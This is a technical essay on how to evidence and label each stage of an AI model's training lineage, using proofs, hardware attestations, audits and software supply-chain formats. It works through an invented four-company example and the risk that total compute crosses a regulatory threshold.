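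At W₂, the attestation ends with a file hash and the audit report begins with a version name. To connect them, the auditor has to hash the stored checkpoint and then establish that the tuning run loaded it. The evidence for loading can be a hash that the training software logged when it read the weights, or the auditor's own observation of the start of the run. With both steps complete, the junction is an audit finding. If the auditor only copied the hash from a spreadsheet supplied by company A, the junction is a developer claim, even though it appears in an audit report.

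Some preference tuning methods also use a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training, and a frozen reference copy that keeps the tuned model from drifting too far. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a proof of such a stage would have to refer to commitments for both. The reference copy is usually the checkpoint where tuning began, so in the example it would be W₂ and would add no new history. A reward model has its own training run, so it needs its own branch in the lineage.

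W₃ is the hardest junction, because the auditor's report names a version and company B's proof contains only c_in. The auditor can connect the name to a file by hashing the output of the tuning run, which gives a value h₃. Somebody then has to establish that one file F satisfies two equations:

SHA-256(F) = h₃

Com(Q(F); r₁) = c_in

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, Q is the public rule that converts the stored weights to integers, and r₁ is the random value in company B's commitment. The companies can check the equations in several ways, and the label for the junction depends on which one they use.

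| How the equations are checked | Label for the junction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Company B proves them in zero knowledge | Proof | Much more computation than an ordinary hash |
| An approved program on protected hardware computes h₃ and c_in from one file and signs both | Hardware attestation | Adds the chip's manufacturer and the program's certifier to the trust roots |
| An auditor who has F and r₁ repeats the computation | Audit finding | The auditor must see the secret weights |
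| Company B states that they hold | Developer claim | Nothing supports it |

If company A had published W₃, company B could reveal r₁, and anyone could then check the junction by repeating the computation, without trusting either company. Revealing r₁ would disclose nothing about the weights, since they would already be public.

### The cost of a proved junction

A zero-knowledge proof of the two equations takes a lot of computation, mainly because SHA-256 suits ordinary processors better than it suits proof systems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints for each block of data, compared with about 75 for one call to a hash designed for proofs. A SHA-256 block is 64 bytes. If W₃ has 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, the file contains about 2.2 billion blocks, and proving its hash takes about 1.6×10¹³ constraints. At the rate they assume,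 a million constraints per second on each GPU, proving the hash alone would occupy one GPU for about 190 days.

The hash would add less than 2 percent to company B's fine-tuning proof, which needs about 11,600 chip-days at the chip speed and proving overhead assumed earlier.

When a proof covers only a short computation, such as inference, showing that it used the committed weights can take most of the prover's time. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports a share of more than 90 percent for some models. Earlier systems often recompute the commitment inside the proof. Artemis instead extends the proof system to work with an outside commitment, which cut the overhead from 11.5 times to 1.1 times for the image-recognition network VGG.

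Artemis works only with a particular kind of polynomial commitment, so it cannot connect a proof directly to a SHA-256 hash. Company A would have to publish a suitable commitment to W₃ as well as the file hash, and the auditor could check that both were computed from W₃. Lycklama and colleagues also warn that some faster methods leak information about the committed data. The risk is greater when many proofs refer to one commitment, as they would if company A licensed W₃ to hundreds of firms.

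### How Atlas links records

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that links stages automatically when they run on protected hardware. A program called an attestation client runs alongside each job. It hashes everything the job reads and writes, records what the job did, and signs the record with a key generated in the protected environment.

Before the job uses an input, the client uses a verification service to check the input's record. If the record passes, the client puts a hash of it into the record for the output. The record for W₂ would contain a hash of the record for W₁, and the record for W₃ a hash of the record for W₂. If somebody later changed the record for W₁, its hash would no longer match the one in the record for W₂. An append-only log stores all the records, which makes it hard to replace a whole chain unnoticed.

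Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas slowed training by less than 8 percent. The prototype relies on Intel's protected environments for ordinary processors, and they describe attestation for GPUs as a remaining difficulty. A run like company A's would therefore need more than the prototype provides.

Their threat model allows for cheating by the companies that run the training, the sites that distribute models and the developers themselves. It treats the log's operators, the verifiers and the model's users as trusted. It also assumes the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Those hardware assumptions are hard to defend for a company that trains on its own machines, now that Chuang and colleagues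 have extracted Intel's signing keys.

The same method could link other kinds of evidence, because anyone can hash an audit report or a proof as easily as an attestation. The hashes would fix which version of each document the later records relied on, but they would not make the documents more reliable or replace the checks on the weights. For example, Company B could put the hash of the genuine audit report into its record and still start its proof from different weights.

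Atlas traces a model's history only as far back as the verifier's policy requires, so it may not detect a missing stage. Suppose company A trained W₂ further on a machine without the client. The new weights would have no record, and a strict verifier would reject them as an input to preference tuning. But if the policy accepted them as a starting point because company A had registered their hash as a known good value, the chain would begin there and the missing stage would go undetected. To detect it, the verifier needs to know in advance which stages to expect.

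### Where an unrecorded step can hide

A process proof rules out an extra step between its two commitments. Starting from the weights in W₃, company B's declared procedure produces exactly the weights in W₄. If company B had added a day of training on other data, it would almost certainly have ended with different weights, and it could not have proved that the declared procedure produced them.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* presents Kaizen, a system in which the trainer produces a new commitment after each iteration, along with a single proof that covers the entire run so far. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of iterations in advance. Akgül and colleagues instead prove each step separately, with hashes of the model before and after it, and combine the proofs into one. A trainer who skipped or reordered an update would fail the checks.

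Random challenges give weaker protection, even when the commitments form an unbroken chain. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer produces all the commitments to the weights. The researchers warn that without an outside witness, the trainer could invent consistent commitments for computations that never took place, so their design includes a separate device that records traffic between machines.

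In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) connect a model to an authorised data set but deliberately do not prove each training step, which lets them generate proofs in under a second. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to that data. The model could still have been trained on other data in other stages.

An attestation covers one execution of a program, but a long training run usually stops and restarts many times. If company A's continued pretraining ran in 90 sessions, it would produce 90 reports with 89 junctions. Each session has to start from the weights and optimiser state that the previous one saved. If the hashes of the saved and loaded state differ, somebody may have trained the model on unprotected hardware in between.

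A claimed stage can include steps that the record leaves out. Company A might have averaged several checkpoints, trained on the answers of a competitor's model and finished with a special data set, and called all of it pretraining. The hash of W₁ would be the same whether or not the record described these steps. Company A might also not have started from random weights. If it generated W₀ from a published seed, anyone could generate the same weights, but it would still need evidence that pretraining started from them.

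Even one missing stage could change the conclusion about the European threshold, because another stage the size of the continued pretraining would raise the total from 9.52×10²⁴ operations to just over 10²⁵.

### Merging the adapter into the base model

Company B could easily leave out a step without meaning to deceive anyone. Its proof covers the training of the adapter, while the base weights stay frozen. Many firms then merge the two, because a single set of weights is simpler to run. For each adapted matrix W, with thin adapter matrices U and V, the merge computes

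W′ = round(W + UV)

where the rounding returns the result to the model's usual number format. No training takes place, so an engineer might not think of the merge as a stage. But it turns one checkpoint into another, and the merged file has a hash that appears nowhere in the earlier records.

The merged model can also behave slightly differently from the base model with the adapter kept separate, because merging rounds the weights. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values near 0.05 are about 0.00024 apart. If the adapter raises a stored weight of about 0.05 by 0.0001, rounding can remove the change.

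Evidence for a merge takes little work to produce. Company B can record the merge program and its rounding rule. An auditor with the base, the adapter and the merged file can then repeat the calculation and compare hashes. If company B had also merged a second, unrecorded adapter, the hashes would differ. Company B could also run the merge on protected hardware or produce a proof of it. If it then compressed the weights to fewer bits for deployment, it would need to record that step too.

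Customers who reach the model only over the internet never see its file, so one more junction remains. Balan and colleagues point out that a training proof is useful to these customers only if they know that their answers come from the same model. A proof of inference could show this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the fastest existing system takes about 15 minutes for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. An attestation from the machine that serves the model is more practical for everyday use.

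### Unproved, unrecorded and unknown

Company A's pretraining stage is known to be unproved. Readers can see where it belongs in the lineage, what company A says about it and that only company A's word supports it. They can ask for better evidence or refuse to rely on the operation count.

Readers can question an unrecorded stage only if it leaves a visible gap. If the record ends with the hash of W₄ and the deployed file has a different hash, readers can ask what happened in between. But if company A hid an extra stage within its pretraining claim, every hash would still match.

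It may also be unclear whether a record is complete. The table for the example lists four stages but doesn't rule out others. If it has no stage for safety training, company A may have skipped that training, forgotten to list it or listed only the stages for which it had documents. The reader should treat whether the training happened as unknown.

A statement that the record is complete needs its own evidence. Company B's proof can support such a statement for the path from W₃ to W₄, but company B cannot know whether company A listed all its stages. A signed statement from company A that it did would be another developer claim. An auditor could strengthen that claim by comparing the record with company A's accounts of computing use to look for large runs that no recorded stage explains. This check would miss small steps such as merges. Merging an adapter with an inner dimension of 16 into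 70 billion weights takes about 2×10¹² operations, or a few thousandths of a second on one chip, which is too little to show up in the accounts.

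## What the label on a stage should record

In the table for the example, two words describe the evidence for each stage, such as "audit finding" or "process proof". With labels this short, it is tempting to rank them on a single ladder:

developer claim < audit finding < hardware attestation < proof

The higher rungs of the ladder depend less on anyone's honesty or judgement. A hospital choosing among twenty models could demand "attestation or better" at every stage, and software could apply the rule. The ladder sometimes ranks evidence correctly. If company B at first only states that its fine-tuning took 10²¹ operations and later publishes a process proof, its evidence has clearly improved.

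### Where a single ladder fails

Suppose company B fine-tuned its adapter on patients' notes, and the hospital wants to know whether the patients consented. The process proof establishes which bytes of data were used, but doesn't cover consent. An auditor could check consent by comparing the notes with signed consent forms, although company B might have forged the forms. The ladder puts the proof two rungs above the audit, even though only the audit provides evidence about consent.

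The ladder also doesn't account for who has access to the hardware. If company A ran its continued pretraining in its own data centre, the attestation is weak protection against company A itself because of the key-extraction attack by Chuang and colleagues. A reader who suspects company A of lying may learn more from an auditor who watched the run, while a reader who fears an outside hacker may prefer the attestation. Two attestations can also differ in strength. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reader need not treat different types of trusted execution environment as equivalent.

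An outcome proof causes more trouble. Company A could prove that W₁ reaches a certain score on some test sequences, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to prove pretraining, and attach that proof to the pretraining stage. The stage, which accounts for 94.5 percent of the model's computation, would then move from "claimed" to "proved". The new label would be literally correct, but the stage's operation count would still rest on company A's word.

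An audit finding can be weaker evidence than a developer claim, even though it ranks one level higher. Suppose an auditor asks company A how many operations pretraining took and writes down the answer. Anyone relying on the finding must trust that company A told the truth and that the auditor copied the figure correctly. Company A's own signed statement avoids the risk of a copying error, so it is slightly better evidence.

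### A partial order

The copied figure suggests a precise rule. Write a piece of evidence as a pair (A, S), meaning that if the assumptions A all hold, the statement S is true. Evidence (A₁, S₁) is at least as strong as evidence (A₂, S₂) if

S₁ ⇒ S₂ and A₂ ⇒ A₁

where ⇒ means "implies". In words, the stronger evidence has to support at least the same statement under no stronger assumptions. A reader who accepts A₂ then has to accept A₁ too, so S₁ follows, and S₂ follows from S₁. The weaker evidence gives that reader nothing new.

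Mathematicians call this a *partial order*, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Two pieces that are each at least as strong as the other count as equal. A proof that covers both company B's data and its operation count ranks above a proof from the same system that covers only the count. The consent audit and the process proof are unranked, because neither statement implies the other. An attestation and an audit that support the same operation count can also be unranked, because the attestation relies on nobody having extracted the chip's keys, while the audit relies on an honest and competent auditor.

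A reader may need only an upper bound on a stage's operations, not the exact figure. The last three stages total 5.21×10²³ operations. If those counts are right and the record has no missing stage, the model stays below the European threshold as long as pretraining took less than about 9.48×10²⁴. An auditor who could establish from computing accounts that pretraining took less than 9.4×10²⁴ operations would settle the question.

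Strictly applied, the rule doesn't even rank a process proof above a bare claim of the same statement. The proof assumes a sound circuit, and the claim assumes an honest and careful company. If the circuit has a missing constraint, the proof establishes nothing, but the claim may still be true. In practice, company B also asserts what it proves, so readers have both pieces of evidence. The statement then follows if either set of assumptions holds:

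A_both = A_claim or A_proof

Each set of assumptions implies A_both, so the two pieces of evidence together are at least as strong as either alone. A label should therefore list all the evidence for a stage, not only the piece on the highest rung. If two pieces conflict, the label should also record the conflict.

Readers can rank more pairs by judging which assumptions are more likely to hold. The hospital may rank the audit above the attestation because it has worked with the auditor for years, while a competitor of company A may rank them the other way. Both can use the same label if it states the assumptions.

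### Nine fields for a stage label

The label on a stage should record a statement and a list of assumptions, which the rule requires. For readers, it should also record what the evidence leaves out, how the evidence connects to the rest of the lineage and whether it is still valid.

| Field | What to enter | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | A sentence that could turn out to be false, with hashes or commitments for both checkpoints | Compare what two pieces of evidence support |
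| Kind of evidence | Process proof, outcome proof, hardware attestation, audit finding or developer claim | Work out how to check it |
| Issuer | The party that produced the evidence | Hold someone responsible |
| Trust root | Every party, device or assumption that has to hold | Compare assumptions |
| Adversary assumed | The most capable cheat that the evidence resists, and what that cheat can reach | See whether it covers the reader's own worry |
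| Left uncovered | Related questions that the evidence doesn't settle | Avoid reading too much into it |
| Junction evidence | How anyone knows that the input was the previous stage's output | Follow the chain backwards |
| Date and revocation status | When the run took place, when the issuer made the evidence, and where to look up withdrawals | Spot evidence that has gone bad |
| Checked by | Who verified the evidence, when, and with what software or access | Decide whether to check it again |

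The issuer and the trust root are often different. Company B issues its own process proof, but the trust roots are the cryptography, the circuit, the setup and the verifier. For a developer claim, the issuer is the trust root. For an AAL-2 audit, the trust roots include both the auditor and company A, because the auditor relied on logs that company A kept.

The adversary field should name a party and its powers, because "tamper-resistant" is too vague. An entry such as "resists company A's administrators, but not a person who can open the server" lets readers check whether the evidence holds against the parties they suspect.

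Issuers have little reason to list candidly what their evidence doesn't cover, so whoever checks the evidence should be able to add to the list. Much of the list can be standard text. For example, no process proof of the kind company B made covers abandoned runs or the legal status of the data.

The later stage's label should record the evidence for a junction. When company A finishes preference tuning, it doesn't know who will use W₃ or how they will commit to it. Company B knows which file it is loading and can collect the evidence then.

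Revocation status can change long after the issuer signs the label. A chip's keys may leak, or researchers may find a fault in a proof library, such as the one that OpenVM fixed in version 1.6.0. A static entry such as "valid" could then be out of date. The label should instead give the software version, a link to a current list of revocations, and the date when somebody last checked that list.

The last field is easy to overlook for proofs. A process proof gives no assurance until someone runs the verifier, but because anyone can run it, each reader may assume that somebody else has.

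### Arguments for and against a summary grade

Nine fields per stage are a lot to read, so some people will want to reduce them to a grade. The best case for grades comes from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering as it passes from source code to customers. Its track for building software has levels 1 to 3. SLSA's designers argue that even someone with passing familiarity can see that a higher level is better, and that levels give producers an obvious next step. They use separate tracks for unrelated kinds of security but add few, because each one makes the scheme harder to follow.

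If a record has no official grade, buyers may invent a cruder one, such as the number of proved stages. A grade can also protect secrets, such as who a developer's suppliers are, because a trusted checker can see the confidential evidence and publish only the grade.

Each SLSA level implies all the levels below it. The kinds of training evidence don't build on each other this way, since a process proof doesn't imply that anyone audited anything. A stage's grade also gives developers an incentive to choose the least expensive evidence that raises it, which could well be an outcome proof for a stage whose process nobody has checked. Some readers will also take a good grade as a verdict on the whole model.

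A grade can also hide the fact that something was never assessed. In *EAT Attestation Results*, Fossati, Voit and colleagues (2026) describe a format in which a verifier reports on protected hardware. Each component gets a one-word status that can be no better than the worst detailed finding about it, so a missing finding cannot lower the status. In one sample report, a component that runs a customer's program has the status "affirming", though the verifier assessed only its identity. They explain that the verifier may not know which code the program should contain, and they leave the reader to complete the assessment. The format lets a reader ask for the status without the detailed findings, but they recommend against this because it reduces the quality of the result.

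These objections are weaker if the grade applies to a stated *target claim*, the statement about the final model that a reader wants the lineage to support. If the target claim is that training the model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, a regulator could publish a policy requiring an AAL-2 audit, a hardware attestation or a process proof for every operation count. The example record would fail this policy because pretraining has only a developer claim. A customer might require only that company B fine-tuned on an approved data set, and the same record would pass.

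SLSA has a format for reporting such results, called a verification summary. A release-candidate version of the format lists the verifier, the time, the policy, the result and the level reached. It can also include hashes of the evidence the verifier used, so a reader who doubts the grade knows which documents to ask for. A grade for a training record should use the same format, with the target claim added.

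### How existing formats identify a statement and its issuer

SLSA's summaries use a wrapper from in-toto, a framework for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which is a file's name and hash, and a predicate, which is what the signer asserts about the file. Software uses a type field to determine how to interpret the predicate. For company A's continued pretraining, the subject would be W₂, and somebody could define a new predicate type with the nine fields.

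Defining a new in-toto predicate type is safer than extending an existing one, because a new type can make the "left uncovered" field compulsory. In-toto's rules, which SLSA follows for its summaries, require software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise. If company A added the field to an existing predicate, older software would skip the warning and accept everything else.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signed claims for AI models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) divides them into three types. An integrity claim connects a model to a hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim describes something about the finished model, such as its benchmark score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A".

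This division would prevent the confusion over outcome proofs. A test score for W₁ is a property claim, so company A could not enter it as evidence about how pretraining went.

CoSAI calls its approach the *claimant model*. The producer signs claims about a model, which shows who issued them. Each customer decides which signers to trust, and can believe a claim if it has a valid signature from one of them. If a claim turns out to be false, the customer can trust that signer less.

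The three forms don't record how the signer knows a claim is true, which is a weakness for a mixed lineage. "Company B produced W₄ from W₃ by procedure P, as attested by company B" would be worded the same whether company B has a process proof or only its engineers' memories. A customer who distrusts company B would dismiss the claim on seeing who signed it, even though a proof is most useful to that customer. Each claim needs another clause that names the evidence and its assumptions.

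Model signing is already in commercial use. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The signatures protect against later alteration but provide no evidence about how the models were trained.

### Trust roots and adversaries in SLSA and the IETF drafts

SLSA's *Build* advises each verifier to keep its own table of the services that build software and the highest level it will credit to each. In one sample entry, a service claims level 3 but the verifier trusts it only to level 2. Verifiers can have different tables, so the format works for readers who disagree about whom to trust.

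A reader of training records could keep a similar table. Its entries would have to be statements and adversaries, because the evidence has no single scale of levels. The hospital's table might look like this:

| Issuer and evidence | What the hospital accepts it for |
|---|---|
| Company A, attestation from its own data centre | Protection against outside intruders; against company A itself, little more than a developer claim |
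| Company A, attestation from an independently run data centre | Which program ran, and on which inputs |
| The auditor, AAL-2 finding | Operation counts of disclosed runs, unless company A set out to deceive |
| Company B, process proof from circuit version 2.3 or later | Everything in the proved statement |

SLSA specifies the adversary in the definition of each level, not in the individual record. Level 3 protects against outsiders who try to compromise the build or steal its signing key, but not against a malicious insider at the build service. SLSA also doesn't cover organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. A model's developer often runs the training service and may have a reason to misstate what happened there, so SLSA doesn't protect against the most likely source of a false training record.

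The two drafts on attestation results are more detailed about hardware. They come from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The format that Voit and colleagues describe has eight aspects, and a verifier can rate each one as affirming, warning or contraindicated, or make no claim about it. Four of the eight matter most for company A's continued pretraining, and a verifier might reasonably rate them as follows:

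| Aspect | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Warning | The chips are genuine, but researchers have published a way to extract their keys |
| Executables | Affirming | The machine loaded only approved programs |
| Runtime-opaque | Affirming | The operating system and other programs cannot read the protected memory |
| Sourced-data | Warning | W₁ came from a stage with no attestation |

A reader learns much more from these ratings than from "attested", but the affirming rating for protected memory has a narrow meaning. The draft defines it in terms of the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and other applications, and does not list a person with a probe on the memory.

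The sourced-data aspect is close to a junction field. The verifier can rate it "affirming" only if all the essential input data came from other attested systems that had no warnings themselves. Company A's stage cannot meet that condition while only a developer claim supports pretraining, so the stage's overall status could be no better than "warning".

These details come from May 2026 drafts and may still change. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* lists newer versions of both from October and November 2026, which are still working drafts. It also lists a proposal for combined reports from an Intel processor and a protected GPU, which company A's machines would need.

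### Markers for missing and unknown stages

The System Package Data Exchange (SPDX) is a format for listing software components and how they relate. SPDX (2024) has relationship types for a model's training data and for evidence. The creator of a record can mark a relationship as complete, incomplete or "noAssertion", which means that the creator makes no claim about whether the list is complete. Company A could list three data sets for W₁ and mark the list as incomplete, so readers would know that there were more.

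SPDX also distinguishes "none" from "no assertion" when a list is empty. Company A's record doesn't mention safety training. Entering "none" would state that the company did no safety training, while "no assertion" would leave open whether it did.

In SPDX, "no assertion" can mean that the creator tried and failed to find the information, never tried, or chose not to disclose it. An auditor would react very differently to a company that lost its old logs and one that refused to discuss them. A training record should therefore include the reason no assertion was made.

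SLSA's verification summary handles gaps less well. It can give the level of the software itself and the number of its dependencies (the components it relies on) at each level. SLSA's sample has five at level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1. Readers have to treat a missing level as having zero dependencies. SLSA also doesn't require the list of dependencies to be complete, so an unlisted component would not be counted.

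For W₄, the equivalent summary would be a process proof for the last stage, plus one attestation, one audit finding and one developer claim among the earlier stages. The count doesn't show which stage has only a claim, or that this stage contains 94.5 percent of the computation. The count would also be the same if company A had left out a stage. SLSA doesn't merge the counts into one overall level.

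The method behind the count is still useful for junctions. To find evidence for a dependency, the verifier looks for a record whose subject has the same hash. If W₂ were listed as an input to preference tuning, software could use its hash to find the attestation for the stage that produced it, but somebody would still have to establish that the tuning run loaded W₂.

In January 2026, SPDX (2026) published a release candidate for version 3.1, which extends the format to hardware, services, safety and operations. These additions could help label stages run on protected machines, though some features may change before the final release.

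### Counter-evidence, confidence and dates

CycloneDX, another format for describing software, treats evidence as part of an argument. Its *Authoritative Guide to Attestations* gives each claim a target and a predicate, which is what the claim asserts about the target. A claim can also list supporting evidence, counter-evidence and the reasoning that connects them. For company A's continued pretraining, the record could list the published attack on signing keys as counter-evidence beside the attestation, so readers would not have to find it themselves.

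One sample in the guide also shows why the exact statement matters. Its predicate is that developers have taken a security course and passed the final test, but its reasoning is that 70 percent of developers have had training this year. Someone who read only the predicate would probably assume that all of them had been trained.

CycloneDX has a conformance score, from 0 to 1, for how far the target meets a requirement. If 70 of 100 employees have finished compulsory training, the score is 0.7. The sample record in CycloneDX's *Attestations* has a separate confidence score, with its own written rationale. The separation is valuable because a single score of 0.8 could mean either that an auditor is certain company A followed its data policy for 80 percent of its files, or that the auditor thinks there is an 80 percent chance it followed the policy for all of them. The guide explains conformance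 with examples but doesn't explain how to arrive at a confidence score, so two assessors could give different scores for the same evidence.

Each piece of evidence in CycloneDX has a creation date, an optional expiry date, an author and a reviewer. The format Fossati and colleagues describe also has issue and expiry times. It keeps assertions taken from the device's own evidence apart from those the verifier added, and it can include the original evidence for an auditor to recheck. An expiry date doesn't replace a revocation check, because someone might extract a chip's keys the day after the verifier issues a report.

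It also matters how soon after training a claim was made. CoSAI distinguishes a claim made when training ends from the same claim made when the developer publishes the model, because an insider could have altered the model in between. It recommends signing as early as possible but still sees value in signing again at publication. If the developer signed W₁ at the end of pretraining and again at release, two signatures over the same hash would show that the file had not changed between them.

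The formats together cover most of the nine fields, but a training record would need to add something to nearly all of them.

| Field | Closest existing feature | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | Subject and predicate in in-toto; target and predicate in CycloneDX | Hashes or commitments for both checkpoints |
| Kind of evidence | Evidence entries in CycloneDX; evidence relationships in SPDX | Fixed terms that separate process proofs from outcome proofs |
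| Issuer | The signer's identity in CoSAI's claims | Nothing |
| Trust root | The verifier's table in SLSA | Assumptions that are not identities, such as a sound circuit |
| Adversary assumed | Level definitions in SLSA | An entry on the label that covers the developer and physical access |
| Left uncovered | Completeness markers in SPDX | Limits of the evidence for the stages that do appear |
| Junction evidence | Matching hashes in SLSA; the sourced-data aspect in Voit and colleagues' draft | The evidence that the run loaded the matching file |
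| Date and revocation status | Creation and expiry dates in CycloneDX | A link to current withdrawals |
| Checked by | The verifier's identity and software build in Fossati and colleagues' draft | For audits, the access that the checker had |

### A record for the four-stage example

The record below is an illustration, not an existing standard. Its companies, dates, version numbers and checks are invented. The letter h marks the hash of a checkpoint file, and the revocation entries are current as of 1 December 2026.

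| Field | Pretraining | Continued pretraining | Preference tuning | Adapter fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | A run of 9×10²⁴ operations turned W₀ into W₁ (h₁) | An approved program read W₁ (h₁), reported 5×10²³ operations and wrote W₂ (h₂) | Sampled logs agree with a run of 2×10²² operations from W₂ (h₂) to W₃ (h₃) | Procedure P, with 10²¹ operations, turned the weights in c_in into those in c_out |
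| Kind of evidence | Developer claim | Hardware attestation | Audit finding, AAL-2 | Process proof |
| Issuer | Company A | Company A, from its own servers | The auditor | Company B |
| Trust root | Company A | Chip makers; the program's certifier; company A, which controls the building | The auditor; company A's logs | Cryptographic assumptions; circuit 2.3, its setup and its verifier |
| Adversary assumed | Outsiders who forge or alter the statement | Intruders and administrators without physical access | Careless staff, but not a company set on deception | Company B, on any machine |
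| Left uncovered | Data sources; steps folded into "pretraining" | Physical attacks; origin of the data | Hidden tuning runs; logs outside the sample | Patients' consent; abandoned runs; any later merge |
| Junction evidence | Company A's word that W₀ was random | Matching hashes, plus company A's word that pretraining produced h₁ | The auditor saw the run load h₂ | Company B's word that c_in commits to the file with hash h₃ |
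| Date and revocation status | Signed 3 February 2026; not withdrawn | Signed 20 May 2026; certificates valid, but a key-extraction attack is public | Issued 30 June 2026; not withdrawn | Made 15 September 2026; no known fault in circuit 2.3 |
| Checked by | Nobody | Company B checked the signature and certificates | Nobody has repeated the audit | A laboratory ran the verifier on 2 October 2026 |

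Of the four columns, adapter fine-tuning has the most rigorous evidence for its stage and some of the weakest for its junction. A one-word label would describe both as "proved". With separate fields, the hospital can see that it should ask company B for better evidence about c_in before asking for anything else about the fine-tuning.

Two further entries cover the lineage as a whole. The entry for other stages between W₀ and W₃ is "no assertion: company A declined to answer". The entry for other stages between the weights in c_in and those in c_out is "none", which the process proof supports.

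## When the weakest stage limits the whole chain

The record for the four-stage example contains a developer claim, a hardware attestation, an audit finding and a process proof. A cautious reader might apply the *weakest-link rule*, which gives a chain the assurance of its least assured stage, and trust the whole lineage no more than the developer claim. The rule suits some target claims, such as a statement that no stage used a certain data set. It greatly understates the assurance for others, and it can overstate assurance if the record omits a stage.

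### The argument behind the rule

Let T be the target claim, and let S₁ to Sₙ be the statements in the record about its n stages. The argument starts from three premises:

1. T is true only if every stage is as the record describes it, so T ⇒ Sᵢ for every i.
2. One false Sᵢ therefore makes T false.
3. The support for a statement cannot exceed the support for anything it implies.

It follows that

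support(T) ≤ min(support(S₁), …, support(Sₙ))

A statement that combines several claims cannot be better supported than any one of them. For example, "company A used licensed text and finished in March" cannot be better supported than "company A used licensed text", because the longer statement is false whenever the shorter one is. We still need to check whether T requires every stage to be as described.

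The support for a stage has to include all the evidence for it, even evidence that isn't on its label. Suppose an auditor searched every storage system company A has ever used and found no trace of data set D. That finding directly supports "no stage used D". It also supports "pretraining did not use D", so the inequality still holds. But a reader who saw only "developer claim" on the pretraining label would underrate both statements.

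The argument shows only that the chain's grade can be no higher than that of its weakest stage. The weakest-link rule makes the two grades equal, which is justified only if the stage statements together guarantee T. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) discuss this condition in *Assurance 2.0* for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or reliable. They call confidence "a 'weakest link' phenomenon" and advise aiming for about the same high level of confidence in every claim. They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. If a step divides a claim into a list of cases, someone has to show that the list is complete and that the larger claim holds whenever it holds for each item.

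A lineage can fail either test, because its list of stages may be incomplete or a property may hold for every stage without holding for the whole. For example, four stages of 4×10²⁴ operations would each be below 10²⁵, but their total would be 1.6×10²⁵.

Even when a chain passes both tests, several slightly doubtful stages can together leave more doubt than any one of them alone. This matters once a reader assigns probabilities.

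### Five target claims

How far the premises hold depends on the target claim.

| Target claim | When one false stage description makes it false | What limits its support in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No stage used data set D | Whenever the stage did use D | The least supported stage, or the completeness of the record |
| The last stage trained on a given safety data set | Only if the error concerns the last stage's data | Company B's proof, and a match between its data and the safety data set |
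| Total computation was below 10²⁵ operations | Only if it hides more than 4.79×10²³ operations | Mostly the pretraining figure |
| At least one stage did X | Only if no other stage did X | The best-supported stage that did X |
| The final model passes a given test | Never | The evidence for the test result |

The weakest-link argument fits the claim about D best, but the reader has to compare the stages on the statement "this stage did not use D", which none of the four labels in the example contains. Company A's attestation lists the hashes of its input files, so a reader could check that none of them is the published file of D. This check would miss D if company A had mixed it into a larger file, because the hash would be different. Company B would have to extend its process proof to show that its committed data contains no record from D.

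Even proving pretraining might not establish that none of the data came from D. For claims about data, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose sampling entries from the committed data set, running a public classifier on them inside the proof and calculating an upper limit on the share of the whole set that it would flag. If 10,000 random entries contained nothing from D, a reader could be 95 percent confident that D made up less than 0.03 percent of the data. In a set of ten billion documents, that could still be almost three million, so the sample supports only the claim that almost none of the data came from D.

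The claim about the last stage needs much less evidence. If somebody shows that c_data, the data commitment in company B's proof, commits to the safety data set, the claim follows, even if company A lied about everything it did. The reader also needs evidence that the deployed model is the output of that stage, but doesn't need to know where the stage's input came from.

For "at least one stage did X", the best-supported stage sets a floor:

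support(T) ≥ max(support(S₁), …, support(Sₙ))

Here each Sᵢ means "stage i did X". If X is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and an auditor confirms that company A's preference tuning did this, a false operation count for pretraining doesn't weaken the claim that some stage did X. Neither would adding ten stages with no evidence. The claim is only that X happened, though, and a later stage could have undone its effect.

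The last claim in the table needs no training history, because an outcome proof can establish the score for W₄. The weakest-link rule would still grade this result as a developer claim because of a pretraining stage that has no bearing on it.

### The operation count

The claim about total computation falls between these cases. A false count does not necessarily make it false. If company A overstated its pretraining, the true total is even further below the threshold. An understatement breaks the claim only if it is larger than the margin that remains:

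10²⁵ − 9.521×10²⁴ = 4.79×10²³ operations

The same margin is a small error for one stage and an enormous one for another.

| Stage | Declared operations | Evidence | Hidden operations that would cross the threshold, relative to the declared figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9×10²⁴ | Developer claim | 5.3 percent |
| Continued pretraining | 5×10²³ | Hardware attestation | 96 percent |
| Preference tuning | 2×10²² | Audit finding | 24 times |
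| Adapter fine-tuning | 10²¹ | Process proof | 479 times |

A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token of text. If the model has 70 billion weights, company A's pretraining figure corresponds to about 21.4 trillion tokens. Another 1.1 trillion would put the model over the threshold. Company A could have exceeded its figure by that much if it repeated part of its data or left an early phase of training out of its count.

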